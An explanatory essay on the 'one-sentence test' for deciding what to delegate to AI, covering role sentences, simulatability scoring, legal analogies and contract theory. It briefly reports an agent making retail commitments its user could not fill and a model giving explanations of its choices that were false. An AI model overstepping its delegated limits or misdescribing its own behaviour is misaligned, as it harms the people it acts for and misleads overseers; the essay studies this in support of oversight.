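# Describing an AI's role in one honest sentence as a test for what to delegate

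## What the one-sentence test asks

The one-sentence test is a rule of thumb for deciding which work to hand to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A person or organisation may delegate a task to an AI only if they can describe the AI's role in one plain, honest sentence. A translator who can write "the AI produces a first draft and I correct it line by line" passes the test. A manager who can only say "the AI sort of handles the customer side" should first work out what the system will do.

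Someone who cannot describe the AI's role in one honest sentence should keep the task for now, but being able to write the sentence doesn't make delegating the task wise. For example, a bank could truthfully write "The AI approves mortgages and nobody looks at them," and the arrangement could still be unwise.

### Delegation and who answers for it

Delegation means giving someone or something else a task and the authority to carry it out. A person who asks a chatbot for three subject lines and picks one has delegated very little, while a person who lets an AI agent run the whole mailing list has delegated a good deal. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or changing files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". It adds that users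 also give up much of their say over how the work gets done, because agents act on vague instructions and fill in the missing details.

Writers disagree about whether accountability passes to the AI along with the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes responsibility and accountability among the things that delegation transfers. Microsoft's guidance for office workers, *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, says the opposite, "Delegating work to AI doesn't transfer accountability." They differ partly because the DeepMind framework also covers delegation to people, who can answer for what they do, whereas an AI system cannot pay damages or lose a licence. The one-sentence test makes sense only on Microsoft's view, because it needs a delegator, a person or organisation that hands over the task and still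 answers for it. Otherwise nobody in particular would have to write the sentence or stand by it.

### One sentence, plain words, honesty

Consider an invented housing-benefit office, which pays part of the rent of people on low incomes. Caseworkers read the applications, check income and savings against the rules, and write to each applicant with a decision. Applications are piling up and the office wants to bring in an AI. Its managers are weighing three role sentences:

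- "The AI helps staff with applications."
- "The AI drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes."
- "The AI decides which applications a person reads."

The one-sentence limit is meant to force a clear boundary. "Helps staff with applications" is short enough but still fails, because it would be just as true of a spelling checker as of a system that works out who gets paid. "Drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes" sets a clear boundary. The system turns notes into a draft, so if it starts emailing applicants, anyone who has read the sentence can tell that it has left its role. A role that needs a paragraph of exceptions probably has no clear boundary, or is several roles.

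Plain words make the sentence understandable to outsiders, such as an applicant, a local councillor or a caseworker in her first week. "Risk-stratified intake routing" might be an accurate name for a system that decides which applications a person reads, but few applicants would know what it meant. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), a paper on AI-generated interfaces in fields such as healthcare and public services, treats plain language as a precondition for a varied group of reviewers to supervise a system and step in. The paper offers this as a design principle, and it seems sensible, since a reviewer who can't follow the description of a system has little to compare its behaviour with.

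The sentence is honest if it matches what the AI does on an ordinary working day, regardless of what the sales brochure or project plan promised. A sentence that was once true can become false without anyone lying, because the work has changed. For example, "Drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes" becomes false if the caseworkers, short of time, stop writing notes and let the AI work straight from the application form.

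If no person ever opens the applications that the system sets aside, "the AI decides which applications a person reads" is accurate. A softer verb such as "prioritises" would hide the fact an applicant most needs to know. Microsoft's *Delegate wisely*, a lesson for teachers, warns that words such as "decided", "knows" and "checked" can shift responsibility from people to the tool. That seems to count against "decides", but the office can use the word and still answer for the outcome.

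### The versions in circulation

The test circulates as practical advice, with no canonical author or founding paper, and its versions differ over what the delegator has to describe. Most require a description of the result. In Flavio Copes' *What AI is useful for*, a lesson for programmers, the first of three questions to settle before handing over work is "Can I describe the result I want?" The other two are whether the AI can have the information it needs and whether the programmer can check what comes back. A guide from Clawdemy includes the one-sentence limit: "Can I describe what 'done well' looks like in one sentence?"

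Collab365's *AI for Work* advises readers to write a "done sentence" for each task before delegating it. For example, the job is finished when there is one spreadsheet with a row per invoice, a totals row, and a list of anything the agent skipped. According to the guide, anyone who cannot write this sentence is "not ready to delegate the task".

The demand for honesty has a different source. *The One Sentence*, a card from an August 2026 newsletter, helps consultants prepare an answer for clients who ask whether AI touched the work. The answer must say honestly where AI was used, name what the consultant is personally answerable for, and be short enough to say in one breath. This is the closest published equivalent of the role sentence, but its purpose is to help people disclose how they already use AI. A companion card, *The Agent Job Description*, is a check on whether an agent is ready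 to use. The reader writes down the agent's job, access, output and off switch, plus a test it could fail. If the reader can't fill in the card, the agent isn't ready. The completed description is much longer than a sentence and closer to a specification, the full written account of a delegated task with its goals, permissions, limits, stopping conditions and checks. The one-sentence test in effect combines the first card's demand for honesty with the second card's check on readiness.

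Other guides use description without making it a condition for delegating. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a manual for its coding agent Claude Code, says "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan." (A diff is a record of which lines of code changed.) How much planning a job needs depends on the description, but the manual assumes the agent will do the job either way. In Anthropic's 2025 course *AI Fluency*, students decide what to delegate one lesson before they learn "Description", the skill of telling the AI what they want. However, they have to form a clear picture of success before dividing up the work, so some describing still comes first.

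The research literature contains ideas close to the test, but not the test itself. Tomašev and colleagues want "clear specifications regarding roles and boundaries" in any delegation. But their list of eleven task characteristics includes verifiability (how easily and reliably someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects), and not whether anyone can describe the AI's role. Many practitioners have arrived at some form of the rule, which suggests that they find it convenient but doesn't show that it is right.

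### Role, method and reasons

An AI's role is what it does in a piece of work: whether it advises, drafts, sorts, decides or acts, on what, and within which limits. Existing scales capture parts of this. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much occupational work agents could take over, grades tasks from no meaningful role for the AI, through step-by-step assistance and partial delegation, to full delegation, where the human only assigns the task and accepts the result. It also estimates the share of working time an agent could absorb. Both measures describe how much work the AI does, but not which work. An AI that drafts a housing office's letters might save as many hours as one that picks which applications get read, but the difference would matter a great deal to an applicant.

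Anthropic's *AI roles as Delegation outcomes*, a lesson for people who make work for an audience, describes five roles: No AI, Consultant, Tool Builder, Co-Creator and Medium. It divides them by whether AI-generated material appears in the finished work. This suits an illustrator better than a benefit office, where an AI that decides which applications a person reads may leave no trace in any letter and so would fall on the same side as using no AI. But the lesson includes a question that also works well outside creative work: which role would you hesitate to say out loud to a client or peer?

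The one-sentence test concerns only the system's role, not its method (how it gets from input to output) or its reasons (why it produced a particular output). In the housing office, "drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes" is a role. The method is how the system picks out the relevant facts and arranges them into paragraphs. An explanation of why Tuesday's letter gave the applicant's savings as £17,000, when the notes had £1,700, would give reasons. An office can pass the test even if nobody there understands how the software works.

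People delegate to one another on the same terms. The head of the office knows what her caseworkers do, but she would struggle to write down how the best of them spot a fake tenancy agreement.

Several published rules require a description of the method, which makes them much stricter than the one-sentence test. WorkClaw, a company that sells AI agents, advises that a task isn't ready for an agent until someone can write clear step-by-step instructions for it. *Can't Explain It Plainly, Shouldn't Automate It*, an anonymous web article, similarly predicts that delegating a task without explaining the process will lead to inconsistent results, errors nobody can trace, and a slow drift away from the expert's own standards. It argues that without an explained process, the expert has no baseline for judging the output. This is only partly convincing, because a caseworker can see that a letter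 is wrong by comparing it with her notes, even if nobody has written down how to compose one. The article does have a point about tracing where the error came from, which is harder.

Describing the result an AI should produce is different from describing its role. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jewellery maker who tells an agent to "increase visibility", and it negotiates large retail orders that she cannot fill. Voloshin, who runs a software firm, blames vague instructions, but a precise target would not have prevented this. "Get my rings into three new shops by spring" is a clear result, yet it leaves open whether the agent may make commitments on her behalf. His remedy, the "intern test", is to give the AI the information for one task, define its output and limit its permissions, which comes closer to stating a role.

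### How description became optional

For most of the history of computing, nobody needed a rule like this, because software could do only what people had already described. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, by the economist David Autor (2024), begins before computers, with the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor. In Taylor's ideal factory of 1911, managers planned each worker's day in advance and handed out complete written instructions. Work like this, which followed rules and required little discretion, was the easiest for computers to take over later, because a program is itself a set of written instructions.

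Much other work was hard to automate because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966, "we can know more than we ..." People tell jokes, ride bicycles and recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules they follow. Before AI, according to Autor, a programmer who wanted a robot to ride a bicycle would have had to specify every relevant step, branch and exception. Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox, and it also kept computers from doing much work that requires professional judgment. An older program could calculate a housing benefit because the regulations specify the arithmetic, but it could not judge whether a landlord's letter was believable.

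Machine learning removed the need to spell out a method, because the system picks up patterns from examples. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing, and writes that AI "gains mastery without explicit instruction". Older software came with a description of its method, at least for anyone able to read the code. With AI, a delegator can hand over a task that nobody has ever described and the system will attempt it, so describing the work is now optional.

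Some engineers now go further and see a fully describable method as a reason not to use AI. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes that software teams justify every agent before building it, and one criterion in favour of an agent is that nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps beforehand. Voloshin similarly advises managers to use traditional software if a process fits on a flowchart. WorkClaw's rule is the opposite, and a team that followed both would have few tasks left to delegate. The one-sentence test avoids this conflict because it doesn't require anyone to describe the steps. But this makes the role sentence more important, since it may be the only description anyone has written. *The Delegation Divide* uses as its reference point agents that work alone on jobs that would take a person several hours, and an agent with a vague role can do a lot of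 unintended work in that time.

### What a describable role should buy

The case for the test rests on three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

The first reason for using the test is that a role that can be described in one sentence has clearer limits, so the AI does fewer things nobody meant it to do. The doubt is that the sentence doesn't by itself limit what the AI can do. The housing office's letter-drafting system may also have permission to send letters, even if its role sentence doesn't mention sending them.

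Oversight means watching, checking and if necessary stopping the AI's work, and it falls to the people responsible for it. A team leader who knows that the AI drafts letters from notes can compare a letter with the notes. If she were told only that it "helps staff with applications", she would not know where to look for errors. The claim is that clear roles make oversight easier in practice, when people are busy and queues are long. It would be wrong if team leaders who knew the exact role still missed the same errors as those given only a vague description.

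The last claim is about contesting, which is when the person affected by a decision challenges it and tries to get it changed. An applicant who learns that an AI decides which applications a person reads can ask for a person to read hers. If the office tells her only that AI helps staff with applications, she has no reason to ask. But she won't learn from the role sentence why the system passed over her application, and she may need to know that to get the decision changed.

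## What the sentence has to say

A usable role sentence has five parts: a verb for what the AI does, the object it works on, the people affected, the limit where its work stops, and the person who answers for the result. The verb, object and limit define the role. The other two parts connect the role to people, and they are easy to leave out because the sentence reads smoothly without them.

### The five parts

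The verb matters most. An AI that advises gives an opinion that someone is free to ignore, and one that drafts produces something for a person to finish. An AI that sorts puts cases in order or into piles. An AI decides if it settles a case without a person, and it acts if it changes something outside itself, for example by paying money or sending a letter. One way to check a verb is to ask what it excludes. "Drafts" excludes sending, while "helps", "supports" and "streamlines" exclude almost nothing.

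The hardest distinction is between sorting and deciding, because it depends on what people do afterwards. Suppose the AI in the housing-benefit office puts the week's applications in order. It has only sorted them if the caseworkers read them all by Friday, but if they never get past the top half, it has decided whose applications a person reads. Two offices using the same software may therefore need different verbs to describe its role.

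The object should cover what goes in and what comes out, since "applications" could mean the forms, the payslips or the letters. Words such as "cases" and "the queue" can hide the people affected, who in this office are applicants waiting for help with their rent. The limit is whatever the AI must leave alone or hand over, such as a sum of money, a type of case or a step like sending. The person who answers for the result should be someone an applicant could ask for by job title, because "the council" is too broad.

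"The AI helps staff with applications" is vague in every part, and the managers can't fix it until they find out what the software does. If they learn from the supplier that it compares figures, they could write: "The AI checks the income on each applicant's form against their payslips and flags any mismatch, but the caseworker decides the claim and answers for it."

"The AI drafts the decision letter from the caseworker's notes" has a good verb and object, but a reader can't tell whether anyone checks the letter before it goes out. A fuller version is "The AI drafts each applicant's decision letter from the caseworker's notes, and the caseworker corrects it, sends it and takes responsibility for it."

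"The AI decides which applications a person reads" avoids the euphemism "prioritises", but it leaves out what happens to the applications nobody reads. It would be true both of an office that pays those applicants straight away and of one that turns them down. The managers of the first office could write: "The AI pays applicants whose claims fall clearly within the rules, up to £150 a week, and passes all others to a caseworker, and the head of benefits answers for the payments." The honest sentence for the second office would be: "The AI refuses applicants it judges ineligible without anyone reading their forms, and the head of benefits answers for the refusals." Many councillors would accept the first arrangement and object to the second, but they couldn't tell from the original sentence which one was in use.

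| Part | Income check | Decision letter | Simple claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Advises, by flagging mismatches | Drafts | Decides and acts, by paying |
| Object | Income on the form, compared with payslips | The letter, from the caseworker's notes | Claims clearly within the rules |
| People affected | Applicants whose figures don't match | The applicant who gets the letter | Applicants with simple claims |
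| Limit | Doesn't decide the claim | Doesn't send the letter | £150 a week; all other claims go to a caseworker |
| Who answers | The caseworker | The caseworker | The head of benefits |

### Scoring a sentence

The writer of a role sentence can't easily judge whether it is clear, because she already knows what she meant. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, test a description of a system by giving it to other people and measuring how well they can predict what the system will do. This measure is called simulatability.

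*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the exercise. In forward simulation, the reader predicts an output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the system will do when the input changes. Scoring a role sentence is closer to forward simulation, although the reader gets a description of the role instead of an explanation.

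The office could run the exercise in an afternoon. Someone other than the author lists actions that the AI might take, such as emailing an applicant to ask for a missing payslip or changing a figure in the caseworker's notes. Staff then check the system's records, or a trial run, to see which of these it does. One group of readers knows only that the office has bought an AI for benefit applications, while another group also gets the role sentence. Both groups mark each action as "will do" or "won't do".

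Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a formula for the score, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain:

S = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

Here a_without is the share of actions that readers predict correctly without the sentence, and a_with is the share they predict correctly with it. S is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so it is the share of readers' mistakes that the sentence removes. A score of 1 means readers with the sentence predict every action correctly, 0 means the sentence makes no difference, and a negative score means it misleads them.

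Suppose there are 20 actions and readers without a sentence get 11 right, so a_without is 0.55. Given "The AI helps staff with applications", they get 12 right. This removes one of their nine mistakes, and S is (0.60 − 0.55) / 0.45, or 0.11. Given the full sentence about drafting letters, they get 18 right. This removes seven of the nine mistakes, and S is (0.90 − 0.55) / 0.45, or 0.78. A euphemism could lead readers to make more mistakes than they would with no sentence. If "prioritises" led them to assume that a person eventually opens every form, and they got only 9 right, S would be −0.22.

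With 20 actions and a single reader, one lucky guess raises the score by 0.11, so the vague sentence's score could easily be luck. The office would need several readers. Mayne and colleagues also warn that the score becomes unstable when readers already do well without help, because the denominator is then very small.

Because the answers come from the system's records, a false sentence scores badly however precise it is. But a low score can also result from the system's inconsistency. To see how much this limits the score, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer could have scored only 0.78. If nobody can write a sentence that predicts what a system does, the system may be too erratic for the job.

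The choice of actions matters as much as the wording. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to describe when they would refuse a request. They found that if a model complied with every request in the training set, a vague description could score as well as a specific one, because there were no refusals to test it against. An office that listed only things its letter-drafting AI does would have the same problem. The list also needs actions the AI doesn't take, such as sending letters and approving payments.

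Having an AI model play the reader could save time, but it may not show whether an explanation helps. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had AI readers predict the outputs of systems that classify text, for example by working out a person's profession from a short biography. They chose cases in which the system was right half the time, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 50 percent. On several sets of texts, the AI readers predicted more than 70 percent of the system's outputs from the task description and the category names alone. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. The AI readers seem to have mostly solved the task themselves and happened to share many of the system's mistakes.

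Poché and colleagues then hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_1". The best-scoring explanation was now one that revealed which label stood for which category but contained no information about how the system worked. The researchers recommend including more of the system's errors in the test. For the housing office, that means choosing actions that common sense would get wrong. It also means keeping the list of actions from the sentence's author, who could otherwise write the answers into the sentence.

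### Whether descriptions help people predict

The published experiments evaluate explanations of particular answers or short statements of policy, both of which differ somewhat from role sentences. Their results on people are mixed.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a "robot's" (OpenAI's GPT-4) answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, an S of about 0.05. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If role sentences work the same way, reading one could make people feel much better informed even though they have learned little.

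The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped most when they contained an explicit criterion that the volunteers could apply to the new question. Volunteers struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous.

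People did much better in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The 29 participants watched agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and predicted their next move. One agent, an engineer, might clear rubble as soon as it found any, or explore every room first. The researchers derived rules that approximated the agent's behaviour, and a language model put the relevant ones into plain language. With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as without them. Participants did about as well with them as with explanations a human expert wrote.

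Two other kinds of explanation did far worse. A language model wrote one kind from samples of the agent's past moves, and the other kind stated the approximate rules in fixed wording. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with the plain-language explanations as with the first kind, and about 18 times as high as with the second. This implies that both kinds left people worse off than no explanation would have. The plain-language explanations drew on the same rules as the fixed-wording ones, so their better results are some support for insisting on plain words.

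The participants were poor judges of what had helped them. They liked the explanations based on past moves about as much as the plain-language ones, and they couldn't reliably spot false statements. An office that asks its staff whether a role sentence "seems clear" may therefore learn very little.

The two studies' results may differ because their explanations covered different things. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a good explanation could reveal the agent's goal, which also governed its next move. Hong and Roth's explanations each justified a single answer. A role sentence is more like the first kind of explanation, since it describes what a system does from case to case. But the search-and-rescue agents moved around a small grid with a handful of possible actions, and an AI agent in an office can do far more.

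Pres and colleagues come closest to comparing vague descriptions with precise ones. They asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to describe in two or three sentences how it handled a category of request, such as requests for hate speech. It had to state what it would refuse, what it would write, and under what conditions. They then trained it to give descriptions that matched its behaviour, and tested the result by having another AI model predict its responses to 400 borderline requests. S rose from −0.09 before training to 0.81 afterwards.

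This is a large improvement for such a short text, but precision accounts for only part of it, because the original descriptions were often false as well as vague and the training corrected both faults. The reader was also an AI model, and in Hong and Roth's wider tests, explanations raised the accuracy of AI readers by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the human volunteers.

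Pres and colleagues also found that without safeguards, training often pushed models towards describing their principle in every situation as "be safe". This could be accurate, given the model's own understanding of safety, but it wouldn't help anyone work out what the model would refuse. To discourage such answers, the researchers used a panel of AI judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, such as utilitarian and duty-based ones. A precise rule should lead all of them to the same verdict. The housing office could similarly ask a caseworker, a councillor and an applicant what a role sentence allows, and tighten the wording if they disagree.

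Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven sets of questions, including whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will quit. Other AI models predicted the tested models' answers, and S for the explanations was between 0.11 and 0.37. When an unrelated model had reached the same answer, its explanations scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower in S than the tested model's own. This is mildly encouraging for people who delegate to an AI, because they have to describe it from the outside.

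However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again killing the men. "Doesn't take active measures" is short, plain and specific, as a good role sentence should be, but it was false.

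### A rule that lets vague descriptions through

A rule that requires a description but doesn't ban vague wording will exclude very little. American courts have applied such a rule for nearly a century. Congress may delegate power to the president or a government agency only if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to follow.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft introduced the phrase in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). An importer had objected when President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Supreme Court upheld the increase because Congress had told the president to aim for a duty that made up the difference between American and foreign production costs. That aim was precise enough that someone with the cost figures could have made a good guess at the new duty.

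In 1935 the Court twice ruled that Congress had failed to supply a principle, both times in provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but had given him no guidance on when to do so. *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned industry-wide codes of "fair competition," a term Congress had never defined.

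Over the next 90 years the Court struck down no other statute for lack of an intelligible principle, although Congress wrote some very loose ones. One let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and another let wartime officials set prices that were "fair and equitable". The most recent major challenge was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about the charges that telecoms companies pay to subsidise phone and internet services for groups such as rural and low-income households. Congress had told the FCC to raise "sufficient" money without naming a figure. The Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, for the majority, read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC may raise what the programmes need and no more. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that Congress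 had set neither a rate nor a cap.

Judges have reasons to be lenient that a delegator lacks. A court that strikes down a statute overrules an elected legislature, whereas a manager who rejects a role sentence only makes a colleague try again. Judges can also use the rest of a statute and its history to interpret a phrase like "public interest", but an applicant has nothing similar to help her interpret "helps staff with applications". Still, the comparison shows how a describability rule weakens when those applying it accept almost any description. If managers read role sentences as generously as the Court reads statutes, "The AI processes applications in the interests of residents" would pass.

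### Rules that ban vague wording

Under the principle of purpose limitation in European data-protection law, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. In Opinion 03/2013, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data-protection authorities, wrote that purposes such as "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" will usually be too vague to count as specified without more detail.

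The Working Party also warned that too much detail can be counterproductive, especially when it takes the form of legalistic disclaimers. It wanted the organisation's staff, the regulators and the people whose data it was to understand the stated purpose in the same way. Pres and colleagues set a similar standard with their panel of judges.

California's rules on automated decisions contain a similar ban. A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone, for example in hiring, lending or housing, must notify them beforehand. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the notice must explain the specific purpose in plain language, and "to make a significant decision" is too generic. A separate rule applies when people later ask how a business used the technology on them. One of its clauses, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7222(b)(1)*, rules out "to improve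 our services" as a description of the purpose. The Working Party had objected to almost the same phrase 12 years before California finalised its rules.

The sentence has to state the AI's role as well as its purpose. "To detect fraudulent claims" may be specific enough as a purpose, but it doesn't specify whether the AI flags a suspicious claim or stops the payment. California's notice partly addresses this. According to National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025), a business must also describe how the technology processes personal information to make the decision. If a person reviews the output but doesn't do enough to count as properly involved, the business must describe that person's role too. For example, it might have to admit that its reviewer lacks the authority to overrule the system, which few businesses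 would volunteer.

The rules also show that the choice of verb can change which technology is covered. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) covered technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking." The last category included a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means its output is used to make a decision without human involvement.

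A hypothetical letting agent in Sacramento ranks applicants by an AI's score and usually picks the top one. Under the draft rules, the agent would have had to give applicants a notice. Under the final rules, the agent doesn't have to if a trained employee considers the score alongside other relevant information and has the authority to choose someone else. Without a notice, the ban on generic wording doesn't apply. A business may therefore care more about whether its AI "replaces" or "informs" a decision than about how precisely the notice describes the AI.

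Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). As of December 2026, nobody knows how strictly the agency will interpret "generic", or whether the notices will tell people much. A business could easily replace the purposes the agency has ruled out with ones that are only slightly better.

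### What writing the sentence does for the writer

Writing a role sentence might also help the writer. A manager who tries to describe what the AI does, and can't, learns before handing over any work that they don't yet have a clear idea of its role. Psychologists have studied a similar experience.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because writing had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

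Later work has reproduced the basic effect for other topics. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found it for political policies and reported that people also became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with larger samples. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A manager could likewise discover that she doesn't understand what the AI will do and delegate the task anyway, although the one-sentence test would require her to keep it for now.

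Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training explanations of an AI model's individual predictions. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers had examined their understanding.

The illusion may not carry over fully to role sentences. Rozenblit and Keil found it strongest for how things work, and weak or absent for procedures, such as baking a cake, and for film plots. A role sentence leaves out how the AI works, so a manager can write one without discovering the gaps in her knowledge. People's confidence also dropped after they had written detailed explanations, which demand much more than one sentence does. The test probably catches a manager who has no idea what the AI will do more reliably than one who has a rough idea but thinks she understands it well.

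Requiring all five parts should make the exercise harder to bluff through. The manager may be sure that the AI drafts letters, then realise when she has to state the limit that she doesn't know whether it can send them.

Even people who write an AI's instructions can misjudge the result. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and, before chatting with it, predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. Their predictions were off for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The researchers measured these traits from activity inside a small language model rather than by rating its replies, so the predictions may have been closer to the chatbots' actual behaviour than these figures suggest.

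Some participants also saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted personality before they used it. They trusted the chatbot more than the others did but didn't revise their instructions any more often. A manager who has just written a role sentence may feel similarly reassured, which is a good reason to try the sentence on a colleague who didn't help write it.

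## What one sentence leaves out

Even a good role sentence won't cover most of what comes up in a working week. The housing office's sentence about decision letters has all five parts, but it gives no guidance on notes that contradict each other, an applicant who reads only Somali, or a violent ex-partner who might open the post. The managers could add a clause for each of these, but new cases would keep coming up.

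Contracts have the same problem. Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation that might arise, and by that definition nearly every contract is incomplete.

### Leaving duties open on purpose

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared two ways of buying work. In a sales contract, the two sides settle in advance exactly what the seller will provide. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose her tasks later, within limits that rule out the tasks she would mind. This suits an employer who doesn't yet know which tasks will need doing, and a worker who doesn't much mind which of the remaining tasks she gets. A council that hires a caseworker therefore has good reason not to list every letter she will write.

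Giving work to an AI agent is more like hiring an employee than making a purchase, because the office wants help with applications it hasn't seen yet. The role sentence sets the limits of that work. In Simon's model, such limits protect the worker, but an AI's limits protect the office and its applicants.

Someone still has to decide the matters the agreement leaves open. In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were trying to explain why one company would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart recalls that they had been thinking about contracts that covered everything. But real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things", so what matters is who has the right to decide about the missing things. They called this the residual control right and argued that owning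 something means holding that right over it.

Hart's example is a power station built next to a coal mine, with a long contract to buy its coal. Ten years later the ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but costs more to burn, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner can therefore supply the dirtier coal, or charge a high price for switching. If the power station had bought the mine, it could have ordered the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager would then have needed permission to try her own ideas, and would have had less reason to look for any.

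A delegator can ask the same question of a role sentence. When a chatbot drafts a letter and waits, the caseworker decides whatever the sentence left out, but an agent that works alone for hours decides by default because it comes across the gap first. One of the office's sentences avoids this by having the AI that pays simple claims pass "all others to a caseworker". That assigns even cases nobody has imagined, without having to describe them, but it works only if the AI can tell when a claim isn't simple.

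### Things people recognise but can't define

Many gaps exist because nobody thought of the case or had time to write it down. Others concern things people recognise easily but can't define. *Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) quotes the American judge Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography in a 1964 case but wrote, "I know it when I see it."

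Their mathematical model represents each possible situation as an endless list of yes-or-no features. A contract can mention as many features as its authors like, but only a finite number. The model contains an event Z for which

μ(Z | A) = μ(Z)

where μ is probability and A is any set of situations that a finite description can pick out, provided it has some chance of occurring. The formula means that no description helps anyone predict Z.

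Suppose Z is "this letter will frighten the applicant", and it is true of one letter in ten. It would also be true of one in ten letters longer than a page, one in ten letters to pensioners about debts, and one in ten of any other group, however many features the office used to define it. Even though everyone knows the odds and can tell afterwards whether a letter frightened the applicant, two people who wanted to insure each other against Z could do no better than having no contract.

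Modelling such events requires unusual mathematics. In the model, each situation has a probability of zero, although together they have a probability of one. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this for situations that can be numbered one, two, three and so on. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model of the kind they want must break this rule. Under standard assumptions, if no finite description helps predict an event, it either almost never happens or almost always does. In 1994, Anderlini and Felli had shown that finite contracts in a more conventional model can come as close as anyone likes to a complete one.

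Frightening letters are therefore probably not undescribable in this strict sense, because words such as "eviction" and "court" surely help predict which letters are frightening. A description can keep improving as it gets longer without ever being complete, and a one-sentence description stops very early.

### A theorem that description doesn't matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that being unable to describe the future needn't matter. Their "irrelevance theorem" applies to people who can't foresee the physical details of a deal but can forecast what the possible outcomes will be worth to them. They can write the contract in terms of those values and fill in the details later. Under the theorem's conditions, they do as well as if they could have described everything at the start.

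The difficulty is getting people to fill in the details honestly. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sets out a procedure for this. Suppose a buyer pays a price that rises with the value she reports, which tempts her to report too little. The goods are worth £100 to her, but she reports £60. The seller may challenge her, in which case she pays him a fine and he offers her a choice between no trade and the goods for £80. If the goods were really worth £60 to her, she would refuse them, and the seller would have to pay twice the fine for a false challenge. But because they are worth £100, she gains £20 by accepting, and her acceptance proves that she lied. Since she can foresee this, she reports the true value and nobody pays a fine.

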